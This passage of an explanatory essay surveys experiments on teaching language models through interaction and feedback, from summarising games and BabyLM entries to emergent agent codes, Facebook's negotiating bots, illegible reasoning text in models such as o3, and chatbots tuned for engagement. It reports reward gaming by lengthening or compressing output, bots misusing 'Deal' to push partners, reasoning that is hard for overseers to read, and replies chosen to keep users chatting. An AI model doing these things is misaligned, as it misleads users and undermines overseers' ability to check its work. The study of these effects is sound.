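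A built-in drive like the one humans evolved might get a machine to talk to people without making it care what happens to them. Byrnes remarked that the high-functioning sociopaths he had known communicated as much as anyone, and probably more than average.

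## Can feedback take a learner from nothing to sentences?

Several teams have tried to teach language to a small model with feedback from a fluent partner. Stöpler and colleagues used a summarising game in one of the experiments that came closest to starting from nothing, and the learner made no progress.

### A game of summaries

In the game, a student model summarises a passage for a second model, the listener, which must answer a question from the summary alone. Suppose the passage says some boats landed in the old harbour, and the question is where they landed. Unless it guesses, the listener can answer only if the summary mentions the harbour.

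The student's reward depends on how closely the listener's answer matches the correct one. The scoring program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, ignoring any gaps. Precision is the share of the listener's words that belong to this sequence, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that do. The reward is then:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

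If the correct answer is "in the old harbour" and the listener writes "the harbour", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.67. A summary that is nearly good enough therefore earns partial reward, where a yes-or-no reward would give it nothing.

The listener was fluent from the start and learned nothing during the game. If both models had been learning, they could have drifted into a private code. Because the listener was fixed, the student mostly had to write something a reader of English could already use.

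Before training any students, Stöpler and colleagues checked whether this reward would favour grammatical English. The more they scrambled the words within each sentence of the passages they gave the listener, the worse its answers became. Removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", made only a small difference. So the reward carries some information about grammar, though not much about function words.

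Stöpler and colleagues then trained a student from scratch, first on next-word prediction with about 70 million tokens of web text, and then by alternating between more of that practice and the game. They left out any penalty for long summaries to make the reward as easy as possible to raise. In all four runs, the reward never rose and the student's output soon turned into nonsense. Adding some training on ready-made news summaries in exploratory runs didn't help either.

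We would expect this if a beginner almost never produces anything that earns a reward. But part of the failure may have been due to engineering. The student had only about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and Stöpler and colleagues had chosen the settings for reward training by testing them on a model that was already fluent. Those settings may not suit a beginner. The result is also evidence against the idea that a modest amount of reading solves the problem, since this student had done some and still failed.

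### The same game with a fluent student

When the student was a fully pretrained model, the reward did rise, because the student wrote longer summaries. They grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70% of it. The student was moving towards copying the passage out, which would pass on every fact without requiring any skill at summarising.

To discourage this, Stöpler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

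score = (1 − λ) × reward − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much brevity matters. For example, a 100-word passage might have two summaries, one of 50 words in full sentences that earns a reward of 0.6, and one of 30 words in telegram style that earns 0.55. With λ at 0.1, the full-sentence summary scores higher, 0.49 to 0.465. With λ at 0.5, the telegram-style summary scores higher, 0.125 to 0.05.

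The students did much the same, dropping function words and including more nouns and verbs as the penalty grew. Basing the penalty instead on how improbable the summary was under the listener model largely prevented this, because even a short string of words without "the" or "of" is improbable English.

Neither version made the students more grammatical, as measured by a program that counts grammatical errors and by BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a BLiMP item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. The pretrained student scored close to 50% before the game began, although it had read an enormous amount of text, so BLiMP was probably a poor measure of what it knew. Training also lasted only 240 steps. The telegrams are more informative, because they show that feedback can change how a model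 writes and that the change follows what is rewarded. Function words were penalized as much as other words and did little to help the listener, so the students left them out.

### How much reading a student needs first

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of pretraining. The researchers trained a small model with the 2019 GPT-2 design and saved copies after it had read 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words. The text included children's books, film subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children. Each copy wrote 331,200 short stories from the same opening, which ended "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". The teacher, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored each story from 0 to 3 for each of readability, coherence and creativity.

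The reward combined these marks with a bonus for length:

reward = (total marks / 9 + 0.4 × number of words / 100) / 1.4

A further term penalised the student for moving too far from its pretrained version. One 82-word story received marks of 1, 2 and 3, which gave it a reward of 0.71. With three zeros it would still have earned 0.23, so a student could gain some reward just by writing longer stories.

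With feedback, the student that had read 20 million words wrote longer stories, but its marks stayed near zero apart from a slight gain in creativity. The students with 90 and 200 million words improved the most. Those with 500 and 900 million gained less, although the 900-million student still finished with the highest marks. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a student of this kind needs to read somewhere between 20 and 50 million words before it can use feedback.

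The paper's most striking claim is that a million words of interaction did as much for the student's storytelling as another 410 million words of reading. After feedback, the student trained on 90 million words scored higher than the one trained on 500 million had scored before receiving any. The million words work out at three per story, presumably the teacher's three marks, so the student received almost no new English, only information about which of its own attempts were better.

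This claim needs some qualification. The 90-million student's average score was 2.3, apparently out of 9, since the score is the sum of three marks of up to 3. Its highest-reward story contains a sentence that begins "She now told her primary harmon they in spite of the name", which few readers would call storytelling. The score also came from the same teacher whose marks the student had been learning to raise, and no human readers checked it. Feedback reduced the amount of text needed but not the computing. The student wrote about 20 million words of its own during feedback, which took 20 hours on one graphics processor, while reading 900 million words took less than 10 processor-hours.

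The feedback barely changed the student's grammar. The 900-million student scored 77.52% on BLiMP before the feedback and 77.53% after it. It got somewhat better at tracking which objects were in which box after a series of moves, improving from 30.3% to 33.1%, perhaps because a coherent story requires keeping track of characters and things.

The threshold of 20 to 50 million words probably reflects these students more than learning in general. If a child hears 100 million words by the age of twelve, which Stöpler and colleagues give as an upper limit, she will have heard 20 million by about two and a half and 50 million by six. Most children hold conversations and learn from other people's reactions well before six. The experiment shows that feedback helps less when students have read less text beforehand, but even 20 million words is a lot of reading, and no student began the feedback without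 any.

### The 2025 BabyLM competition

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on no more text than a child might hear. In 2025 the organisers added a track for learning by interaction, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The student model could receive at most 100 million words from books and its teacher model combined, and could write at most 100 million words itself. The teacher could score the student's sentences, correct them or reply to them. The student couldn't see the teacher's internal workings or the probabilities the teacher assigned to words, because it could use them to copy the teacher's knowledge directly.

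In the organisers' baseline, the student continued a piece of text, and the teacher rewrote the continuation to be more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student first learned to predict the corrected text, then to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

Four teams entered ten models, and the storytelling student model by Mayer Martins and colleagues won. The overall score averages performance on language tasks with a measure of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's.

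| Model | How it learned | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling student (winner) | Text, then marks from a teacher | 37.6 |
| Interaction baseline | Text with a teacher's corrections | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 baseline | Text only | 36.2 |
| Best GPT-BERT baseline | Text only | 43.5 |

The gap between the winner and GPT-BERT, the best text-only baseline, is almost six points, but GPT-BERT is a different and better design for small amounts of data. The GPT-2 baseline is therefore a closer comparison for measuring the value of interaction, and the winner beats it by 1.4 points. Much of that lead probably existed before the teacher had marked any stories. One of the winner's largest advantages was in predicting how people turn invented adjectives into nouns, as in "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Its correlation with people's choices was 0.70 before the feedback and 0.71 after it, compared with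 0.50 for the GPT-2 baseline.

Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora", though they intend to keep exploring it. This is a fair summary of the results at the time, but one year of entries from four teams is weak evidence about how effective interaction will eventually be.

### Practising conversation

Writing stories for marks is very different from conversation. Two other studies from 2025 used dialogue, and both found that a student can improve at what its teacher rewards without improving much at anything else.

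Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, pretrained a model only on conversations between children and their caregivers, about 10 million words. They tested whether it could tell a child's real reply from a random one of the same length. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the BabyLM competition's interaction baseline. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, it scored 56%, compared with 72% for the baseline.

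They then tried four rewards. One counted the words that the student's reply shared with a reply written by a teacher model, and another measured how similar the two replies were in meaning. A third was a score out of 5 from a different model. The last compared the probability the teacher model assigned to the student's reply with the probabilities it assigned to ten of its own. With all four rewards, the student's scores for recognising a real reply fell, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Its BLiMP scores changed by no more than about a point.

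The fourth reward rose until the teacher assigned the student's replies a higher probability than about eight of its own ten replies, but the student's scores on the grammar and dialogue tests fell slightly. This is probably because a reply's total probability falls with each added word, which favors short stock replies, so the student may have learned to give safe ones.

Padovani and colleagues did raise the student's score another way, from 64.3% to 68.4%. They showed it 18,000 pairs of replies, each containing what a child really said and a random alternative, and trained it to prefer the real one. But this method gives the student more examples of what speakers say, so it is closer to exposure than to learning from the consequences of speaking. Padovani and colleagues describe the project as a pilot and did not search for the best settings, so better rewards might do more.

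In a 2025 study, Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi rewarded a child model for utterances that were unlikely to make a parent ask what it meant. The model produced fewer ungrammatical utterances, but the effect on standard grammar tests was mixed or absent. Xu and colleagues' toddler model likewise became easier to understand without becoming more grammatical.

In the second dialogue study, *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the teacher supplied better sentences as well as judgments. Salhan and colleagues first looked at how small models converse without such training. When asked what it liked to do in summer, BabyLlama, an earlier competition entry, repeated the question and added, "The months are hotter and colder." Salhan and colleagues then pretrained their own student on 100 million words and had it continue transcripts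 of telephone calls. A teacher rewrote each reply to make it more coherent and less repetitive, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten version.

Human judges read ten conversations of eight turns between these students and a teacher. They found that the better students wrote grammatical sentences that followed on from one another, but failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. It is also hard to tell what caused the gain in grammar. On BLiMP, students that processed shorter stretches of text scored about 75%, those that processed longer ones scored about 56%, and the base model scored 70%. So large a gap between two versions of the same method suggests that the length of text mattered more than the teacher.

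Salhan and colleagues also tried a teacher that started with simple sentences and moved on to harder ones, as parents are often thought to do. This added little, and going from hard to easy instead gave similar scores on the standard tests, so the order doesn't seem to have mattered much for these students.

In preliminary experiments, student models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep a conversation going. They repeated themselves or became incoherent, and reward helped them only inconsistently. This is consistent with Mayer Martins and colleagues' conclusion that feedback needs some language ability to build on. The two studies found different minimums, as one would expect if the minimum depends on the task.

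### Learners that began with no language

A few earlier experiments that began with learners that knew no words had more success, but in all of them the learner had a source of ready-made language.

The learner in *Listen, Interact and Talk* (2017) stood in a simulated world with objects to its north, south, east and west. A scripted teacher asked questions such as "where is apple", described an object and had the learner repeat the description, or waited silently for the learner to speak. The learner had to compose its sentences word by word. It received +1 if its sentence exactly matched an acceptable one and −1 if it didn't. The teacher also said the correct sentence, sometimes with "yes" or "no" in front.

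The final test covered objects in places where the learner had never been questioned about them. A learner trained on reward alone answered 0.0% of the questions correctly. It almost never produced a sensible sentence by chance, so its reward could stay at −1 and give it nothing to learn from. A learner that only imitated the teacher got 75.1%, and one that combined imitation with reward got 98.3%.

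This machine did go from nothing to sentences through interaction, if interaction includes the partner's speech. But the language was tiny, with only a few sentence patterns about objects and directions, and the teacher supplied the correct sentence after every attempt. The result shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work for a language in which most sentences are new.

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) used ordinary English text to train a student model that began with random settings. The training alternated between three steps of next-word prediction and one step of interaction, in which the student received the first five tokens of a sentence and wrote a continuation. A pretrained teacher model wrote its own continuation as a demonstration.

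The reward was adjusted for the student's "age", the number of training steps it had taken. A separate model estimated how many steps of ordinary training a model usually needs to write text of the same quality, and the reward was the logarithm of the ratio of that estimate to the student's age. If the student wrote at step 500 like a typical model at step 5,000, the reward was positive, but if it still wrote that way at step 50,000, the reward was negative. Parents similarly delight in "want cup" from a one-year-old and expect more from a five-year-old.

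Ma and colleagues then measured how soon the student learned common words. The first column of figures below gives the approximate number of steps before the student's uncertainty about a word fell halfway from its highest level to its lowest. The second averages over a range of thresholds, from halfway to nearly all the way. Both columns are converted from the published logarithms.

| Training | Halfway | Average over stricter standards |
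|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 870 | 1,500 |
| With the student's own attempts | 790 | 1,600 |
| With the teacher's demonstrations | 400 | 1,400 |
| With both | 130 | 890 |

Without demonstrations, the student's own attempts barely helped, and on a second collection of text they slightly slowed its learning. Combined with demonstrations, they made a large difference, which is good evidence that trying things out helps a learner that also has examples to imitate. The advantage was much smaller by the stricter standards, which suggests that interaction helped more with a first rough grasp of a word than with mastering it. Three in every four steps were ordinary next-word prediction, so the experiment didn't test how the student would have done on interaction alone.

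*Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Evan Liu, Chelsea Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports the best result for reward without a teacher, in a task that involved reading. An agent had to find a particular office in simulated buildings, and the office's location varied between buildings. Each building had a floor plan with a short written description of where the office was, which the agent could see as an image if it went to look. Nobody rewarded the agent for reading or told it what the words meant. It learned to consult the plan and walk quickly to the right office, and it could handle some phrases and layouts it had not seen in training.

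This is a small-scale version of Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot. The agent acquired some language because language saved it time. But it only had to understand, which is much easier to learn from reward than speaking. The sign always supplied a correct sentence, and the agent only had to learn where to walk, with a limited number of places to try. A speaker has to find the sentence itself among a vast number of strings. So an AI that starts from nothing might well learn to follow instructions before it could give any, and reward alone might teach it a good deal about following them but almost nothing about giving them.

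### A test with a more capable learner

The language models in these experiments had at most about 135 million parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, roughly five thousand times as many. Size matters here because it can affect how a learner uses its failures. After a useless summary, Stöpler and colleagues' student could only become slightly less likely to write the same thing again. It couldn't form a theory about what had gone wrong, change one word and see whether the answer improved. Kenneth Pike tested his guesses this way on stage and made progress in an hour. A learner with that kind of intelligence but no language might do far better than these students, and the experiments don't rule that out.

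The teachers were models or scripts too. A person marking one story a minute without a break would have needed 230 days to get through the 331,200 stories that each of Mayer Martins and colleagues' students wrote. Using a model as the teacher makes the experiment possible but less like real life. A student trained on one model's feedback may be learning that model's quirks, as Padovani and colleagues' students perhaps did.

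Nobody seems to have tried the most important experiment, giving feedback from a fluent partner to a highly capable learner that has never encountered language. One reason is that the most capable general systems available are language models, which already know what they would have to learn. A researcher would first have to build a capable learner some other way, perhaps by training it on silent video, games and the control of a simulated body, with all speech and writing removed. It should be able to solve new practical problems before anyone talks to it.

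The researcher could then put copies of this learner in a world where a fluent partner controls things the learner needs, and treat the copies differently.

1. One copy receives only reward when the partner is satisfied.
2. A second receives the same kind of reward and also hears the partner's replies to what it says.
3. A third hears the partner's replies but receives no reward for communicating.
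4. A fourth hears recordings of the second copy's conversations and can't influence them.

If the first copy learned to speak in sentences, reward alone would be enough for a capable learner, despite Turing's worry about how narrow that channel is. If only the second and third succeeded, the learner would need to hear replies to its own attempts, and the difference between those two copies would show how much reward adds. If the fourth learned as fast as the second, the defenders of pretraining would be right that learning comes from exposure, since both copies would have heard exactly the same words. The final test should use people who took no part in the training and requests the learner hasn't made before, so that it can't pass by using a code that only it and its partner know.

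A success would settle more than a failure, because if every copy failed, defenders of interaction could say that the learner wasn't capable enough, as they can about today's small students. For a failure to be informative, the researcher would have to repeat the test with increasingly capable learners and record how many of the partner's words each one needed before it could make itself understood. If the number fell steeply as ability rose, that would be a reason to think a sufficiently capable AI could learn from a few conversations. If it hardly fell, more capable learners would still need to hear a great deal of the language.

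## Would the result be human language or a private code?

A learner may make itself understood without using a human language, because a reward for successful communication is the same for any set of signals that works equally well.

### Many equally good codes

In the smallest reference game, a speaker sees either a cup or a spoon and sends either a beep or a buzz. A listener who can't see the object hears the signal and picks cup or spoon. Both players earn 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a beep stands for the cup and a buzz for the spoon, they earn 1 every time, and they do just as well with the signals swapped. If the speaker beeps for both objects, the listener can only guess, and they earn 0.5 on average. The reward therefore discourages useless codes, but chance decides between the two good ones. If the first beep happens to lead the listener to pick the cup correctly,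 both players become a little more likely to repeat that pairing, and each further success strengthens the habit.

With n objects and n signals, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, because the first object can have any of the n signals, the second any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. That is 6 codes for three objects and 3,628,800 for ten. If two pairs of players each settle on one of these codes at random, their codes will match on one object on average, however many objects there are. The English names for ten objects are one of these millions of codes, and players who have never encountered English have no reason to arrive at it.

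The structure of a code is almost as arbitrary as its vocabulary. Suppose 64 objects vary in colour, style and shape, with four options for each, and each message consists of three symbols from a set of four. There are 64! perfect codes, in which every object has its own message, and that number has 90 digits. Only 82,944 of them (3! × 4! × 4! × 4!) always use the same position in the message to describe the same attribute. Codes like these are compositional, which means they build messages from parts with stable meanings, as English does when it uses "red" for both cups and doors. A compositional code has an advantage only when the players meet objects they haven't practised with, since a memorised list doesn't include those objects.

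### Codes that agents invented

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two small neural networks play the game with photographs of 463 kinds of object. The sender received two pictures, with the target identified, and sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The networks soon succeeded almost every time, but one type of sender did so with only two symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues thought these roughly meant "living" and "non-living". The symbols can't have meant only that, because the networks chose correctly 99% of the time even though many pairs showed two living or two non-living things. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found that networks trained on this game could also play it with pictures of random noise, so the symbols apparently described visual details that no person would think of naming.

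To bring the code closer to English, Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender spend half its training learning the usual names of objects. People who saw its words then guessed the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sender also extended its vocabulary sensibly, using "dolphin" for a patch of sea. But it had learned that word through exposure to labelled pictures, and only its use of the word came from the game.

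Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, tried to produce structured communication without using any human language. Their agents moved around a simulated world of coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. They could broadcast symbols from a list of 20.

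OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) describes how often the researchers had to intervene. Some agents repeated a single symbol with gaps of different lengths, like Morse code, so the researchers put a small cost on every utterance and favoured finishing quickly. Others, given a large vocabulary, used one symbol for a whole sentence such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". The researchers therefore rewarded symbols that were already popular. The reward for a symbol was the logarithm of:

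p = (times this symbol has been used) / (α + times any symbol has been used − 1)

Here α is a constant. If α is small, a symbol used 300 times in the last 1,000 symbol uses scores about −1.2, and one used 3 times scores about −5.8. Rare symbols score lower, so the agents reuse common ones. When agents began to identify landmarks by position, as in "top-most", the researchers removed their shared sense of direction.

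After these changes, the agents sent sequences such as "go to" followed by "green". But the researchers supplied the English labels, and the agents could have swapped any two symbols without losing reward. The experiment shows that a simple structure can arise without human examples if designers penalise the many alternatives.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) measured how much restriction this takes. An answerer agent saw an object with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. A questioner agent had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions, each a single symbol. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

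| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first question? | Success on practised objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a code number for the whole object. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the agents had exactly enough for a compositional code, with one symbol for each attribute and each value, but they didn't find one. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first. Each symbol kept the same meaning only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four and erased its memory between questions, so that "1" always meant blue in reply to the question about colour. All three codes earned full reward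 in training, so training for success alone gave the agents no reason to prefer the third.

### The Facebook negotiators

These agents started with no human language. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory started with agents that already spoke some English, and found that the agents could lose it through practice. In their game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The items are worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither knows how the other values them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

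When both copies of the bot could learn, their language moved away from English. One bot produced "Balls have zero to me to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said the bots got no reward for keeping to English. He compared their usage to saying "the" five times to ask for five of something.

In July 2017 news outlets reported that alarmed researchers had shut the bots down. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so it stopped some experiments and changed the training. Facebook had described both the drift from human language and the remedy in its June announcement.

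To solve this problem, the researchers kept one of the two copies fixed as an imitator of people, and gave the other copy a round of learning from human dialogues after every four rounds of learning from reward. This kept the bots' English fluent, and most of the people who negotiated with them didn't notice that they were machines.

Some drift remained. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts what a person will say next. Perplexity rose from 5.47 before the practice to 5.86 after it, though they note that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

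The strongest bot, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, often began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Its sentences were good English, but it no longer used "Deal" to mean that it accepted an offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues "I agree" usually came near the end, so the bot expected the phrase to make its partner accept. People found this frustrating. Against the fixed imitator, the strongest bot reached agreement in 94.4% of negotiations, compared with 87.9% for the bot that only imitated people. Against people, it reached agreement in 57.2%, compared with 76.5% for the other bot, mainly because people walked away from a stubborn opponent. Training with a fixed partner had kept the bot's words English but had rewarded a way of using them that didn't work on people.

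### Human examples first

OpenAI next planned for Ryan Lowe and Igor Mordatch to connect the invented languages with English by having the agents talk to English-speaking ones. Three years later, *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared teaching agents from human examples before and after self-play, meaning practice with each other. Starting with the examples worked better than having agents invent a code first, both in a game about listing an object's properties and in one about picking out a photograph from an English description.

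The counting argument suggests why examples help more before self-play than after it. If a learner first learns four of ten words from examples, 720 (6!) perfect codes remain instead of 3,628,800 (10!). If the learner has already invented a code, the same examples may correct four words and leave the other six wrong. Lowe and colleagues saw this in a small version of their game, where examples given after self-play corrected only the words they covered.

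Even with the better order, 720 codes remain possible instead of one. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 English examples and through self-play, and the agents did slightly better with their own partners than with the others. Each pair had apparently filled the gaps in the examples in its own way. Training many agents and merging them into one gave better results, presumably because habits peculiar to one pair tend to cancel out.

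Another approach is to let reward change what a model says but not how it says it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks it out. They first had people play, with the speaker choosing from captions that other people had written. On difficult pairs, listeners picked the right picture 81% of the time when given a random caption of the target, and 97% of the time when the caption was chosen with the other picture in mind. The speaker therefore had to pick out a detail that distinguished the two pictures, as well as use good English.

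Lazaridou and colleagues explain that using reward to adjust the speaker, the model that writes captions, overwrites some of what it learned from human captions, so its language drifts. They expected less drift with a fixed listener trained on human captions than with one that learned alongside the speaker. Even with a fixed listener, reward can still overwrite any of the speaker's English that the listener doesn't need. They also added a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their preferred design, they froze the speaker, had it produce 20 captions, and used reward only to train a second component to choose among them. This design communicated with people better than the others.

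Freezing the caption writer ensures that the captions are English sentences, but not that they keep their usual meaning. If the listener were learning too, a caption true of both pictures, such as "Jenny is sitting", could come to mean "the one with the bear".

### Reasoning text that only the model has to use

Today's reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Their training often rewards the final answer but not whether a person can follow the reasoning. The model uses its earlier steps to write the later ones, so it is both speaker and listener, and the two change together, as they did in the Facebook experiment.

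DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a required layout. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's working was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the working that belonged to the target language. For a question in English, working with 80 English words and 20 Chinese ones would get a reward of 0.8. This made the working more readable but slightly lowered performance. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, a test on a smaller model showed the loss in programming but not in mathematics. The loss was small, but it means the most readable working wasn't quite the most useful to the model.

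A mixture of Chinese and English is hardly a private code, since a bilingual reader can follow it. The written reasoning of some later models is harder to follow. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to interpret.

It isn't clear whether such words mean anything to the model. Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most wrote partly illegible working, which no user had to understand, and then a readable answer. When he made a model answer from only the legible parts of its working, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the odd text may be a harmless leftover of training,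 reinforced because it happened to come before a reward.

### Signals for strangers

Off-belief learning is a way to prevent private codes without using human examples. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) and tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own. It aims to train an agent to play well with partners it has never met. As *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the agent learns to treat other players' past actions as if they were random.

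Suppose you hold a card that is equally likely to be red or blue. Your partner can see it, but you can't, and she coughs. If the two of you have practised a code in which a cough means red, you know the card is red. Under off-belief learning, you assume that she was as likely to cough at a blue card as at a red one, say with probability ½ in each case. By Bayes' rule:

P(red | cough) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

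Suppose an agent interprets another player's actions as if she chose them at random. The agent then learns nothing about her card from a cough, but if she turns the card round, it can see that the card is red, whatever her reason for turning it. In general, the agent's belief about the full course of play τ, given the part τⁱ that it has observed, is P(τ | τⁱ, π₀), where π₀ is the assumed random player. Training scores the agent on imagined situations drawn from this belief, so it gains nothing from a private code and learns to turn cards round instead of coughing.

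Agents can build on this in levels. A second-level agent assumes that past actions came from a first-level player. If a partner shows you one card out of five, you can infer that she picked the one most useful for you to know about, and perhaps that you should play it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) orders agents by these levels, from those that read actions only for their literal content to those that read more and more into them. Strangers who reason the same way can reach the same interpretation without agreeing on it beforehand.

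This method couldn't produce English on its own. Nothing about the sound "cup" connects it to a cup, so a first-level agent would treat the word as meaningless noise and hold up the cup instead. Holding up objects might still be a good way to begin with a stranger, as Kenneth Pike did with leaves and sticks.

### A listener who doesn't adapt

Now suppose the listener is a person who knows English and won't learn anything else. In the game with the cup and the spoon, let the two signals be the words "cup" and "spoon". Two learners could swap the words' meanings and do just as well, but with this listener the swapped code earns no reward. With ten objects and their ten English names, only one of the 3,628,800 possible codes earns full reward. Since the listener won't learn a new code, a learner that keeps getting better at the game must move towards English.

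The AI's language will move toward human language only as far as the reward requires, and people understand many phrases they would never say. "Cup want", "give cup" and "cup, cup, cup" would all get the cup. If each word takes time or carries a penalty, the learner will favour the shortest phrase that works, which is why the students in the 2025 summarising game dropped words like "the" even though their listener never changed. The learner could also keep using "left" to mean right and "right" to mean left if nobody ever asked it for directions.

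The learner should therefore pick up grammar first where mistakes cause misunderstandings. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" call for different help, so a learner that reports accidents has a reason to get word order right. It has much less reason to learn when to use "a" or "the", so its users might have to reward good English for its own sake.

Real people adapt to a learner's signals. Parents learn that "baba" means the bottle, and a man who lives with one household robot for years might learn what its beeps mean. Batra told Pacific Standard in *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that bots practising with people would probably drift from English about as much as people playing together would, and that human communities develop jargon all the time. A learner with a single devoted user could therefore end up with a code that only the two of them understand.

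A system with millions of users is less likely to develop a private code. A meaning it works out with one user will fail with the next, and what its users already share is mostly their ordinary language. But if they all hear the same unusual word from the system, they may start using it themselves. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in YouTube videos used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

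## What rewards for approval and engagement teach

Chatbots with millions of users are already fluent, so user feedback doesn't have to teach them language, but it can still change what they say. What they learn to say depends on which part of a user's reaction the developer turns into a reward.

### Three ways to score a conversation

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his washing machine won't drain. If the chatbot asks whether he has cleaned the filter, he realises he hasn't, cleans it, and leaves after two turns with a working machine. If the chatbot instead offers sympathy, praises his patience and asks what he was washing, they chat pleasantly for ten turns and the machine still doesn't drain.

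A task reward depends on whether the user got what he came for, an approval reward on the rating he gives, and an engagement reward on how long or how often he talks to the system. The percentages below are invented.

| Reward | Practical reply | Charming reply |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the machine drains | 1 | 0 |
| Engagement: number of turns | 2 | 10 |
| Approval: chance of a thumbs-up straight away | 70% | 80% |
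| Approval: chance of a thumbs-up the next morning | 95% | 20% |

Counting turns favours the charming reply by five to one. Approval could favour either reply, depending on when the chatbot asks for it. Engagement could too, depending on how the developer measures it. If the reward counted visits over the next month instead of turns, it might favour the practical reply, because people go back to a chatbot that has fixed something for them.

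### Chatbots tuned to keep their users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned one of its chatbots for engagement. The chatbot was a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

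They then trained a much smaller reward model on records of past chats to predict how a user would react to a reply. Nobody had to rate anything, because a reply counted as good if the user kept writing and bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply. In live use, the chatbot drafted four replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own parameters stayed fixed, as in the design Lazaridou and colleagues preferred for their caption writer.

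The main test followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. It compared three reward models with having none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A gain of 30.3% means that about 130 users remained for every 100 who would have otherwise. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so even two measures of engagement can favour different replies.

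Approval was a poor signal on this app. Users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to language. Adding one second to the chatbot's response time shortened conversations by 3%.

The retention test was large enough to be good evidence that users' behaviour can serve as a reward, but the paper is rough. Irvine and colleagues say in the abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer, although the largest gain in their results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. They also assumed that people who stay are enjoying themselves, and didn't measure whether the conversations benefited them.

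### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

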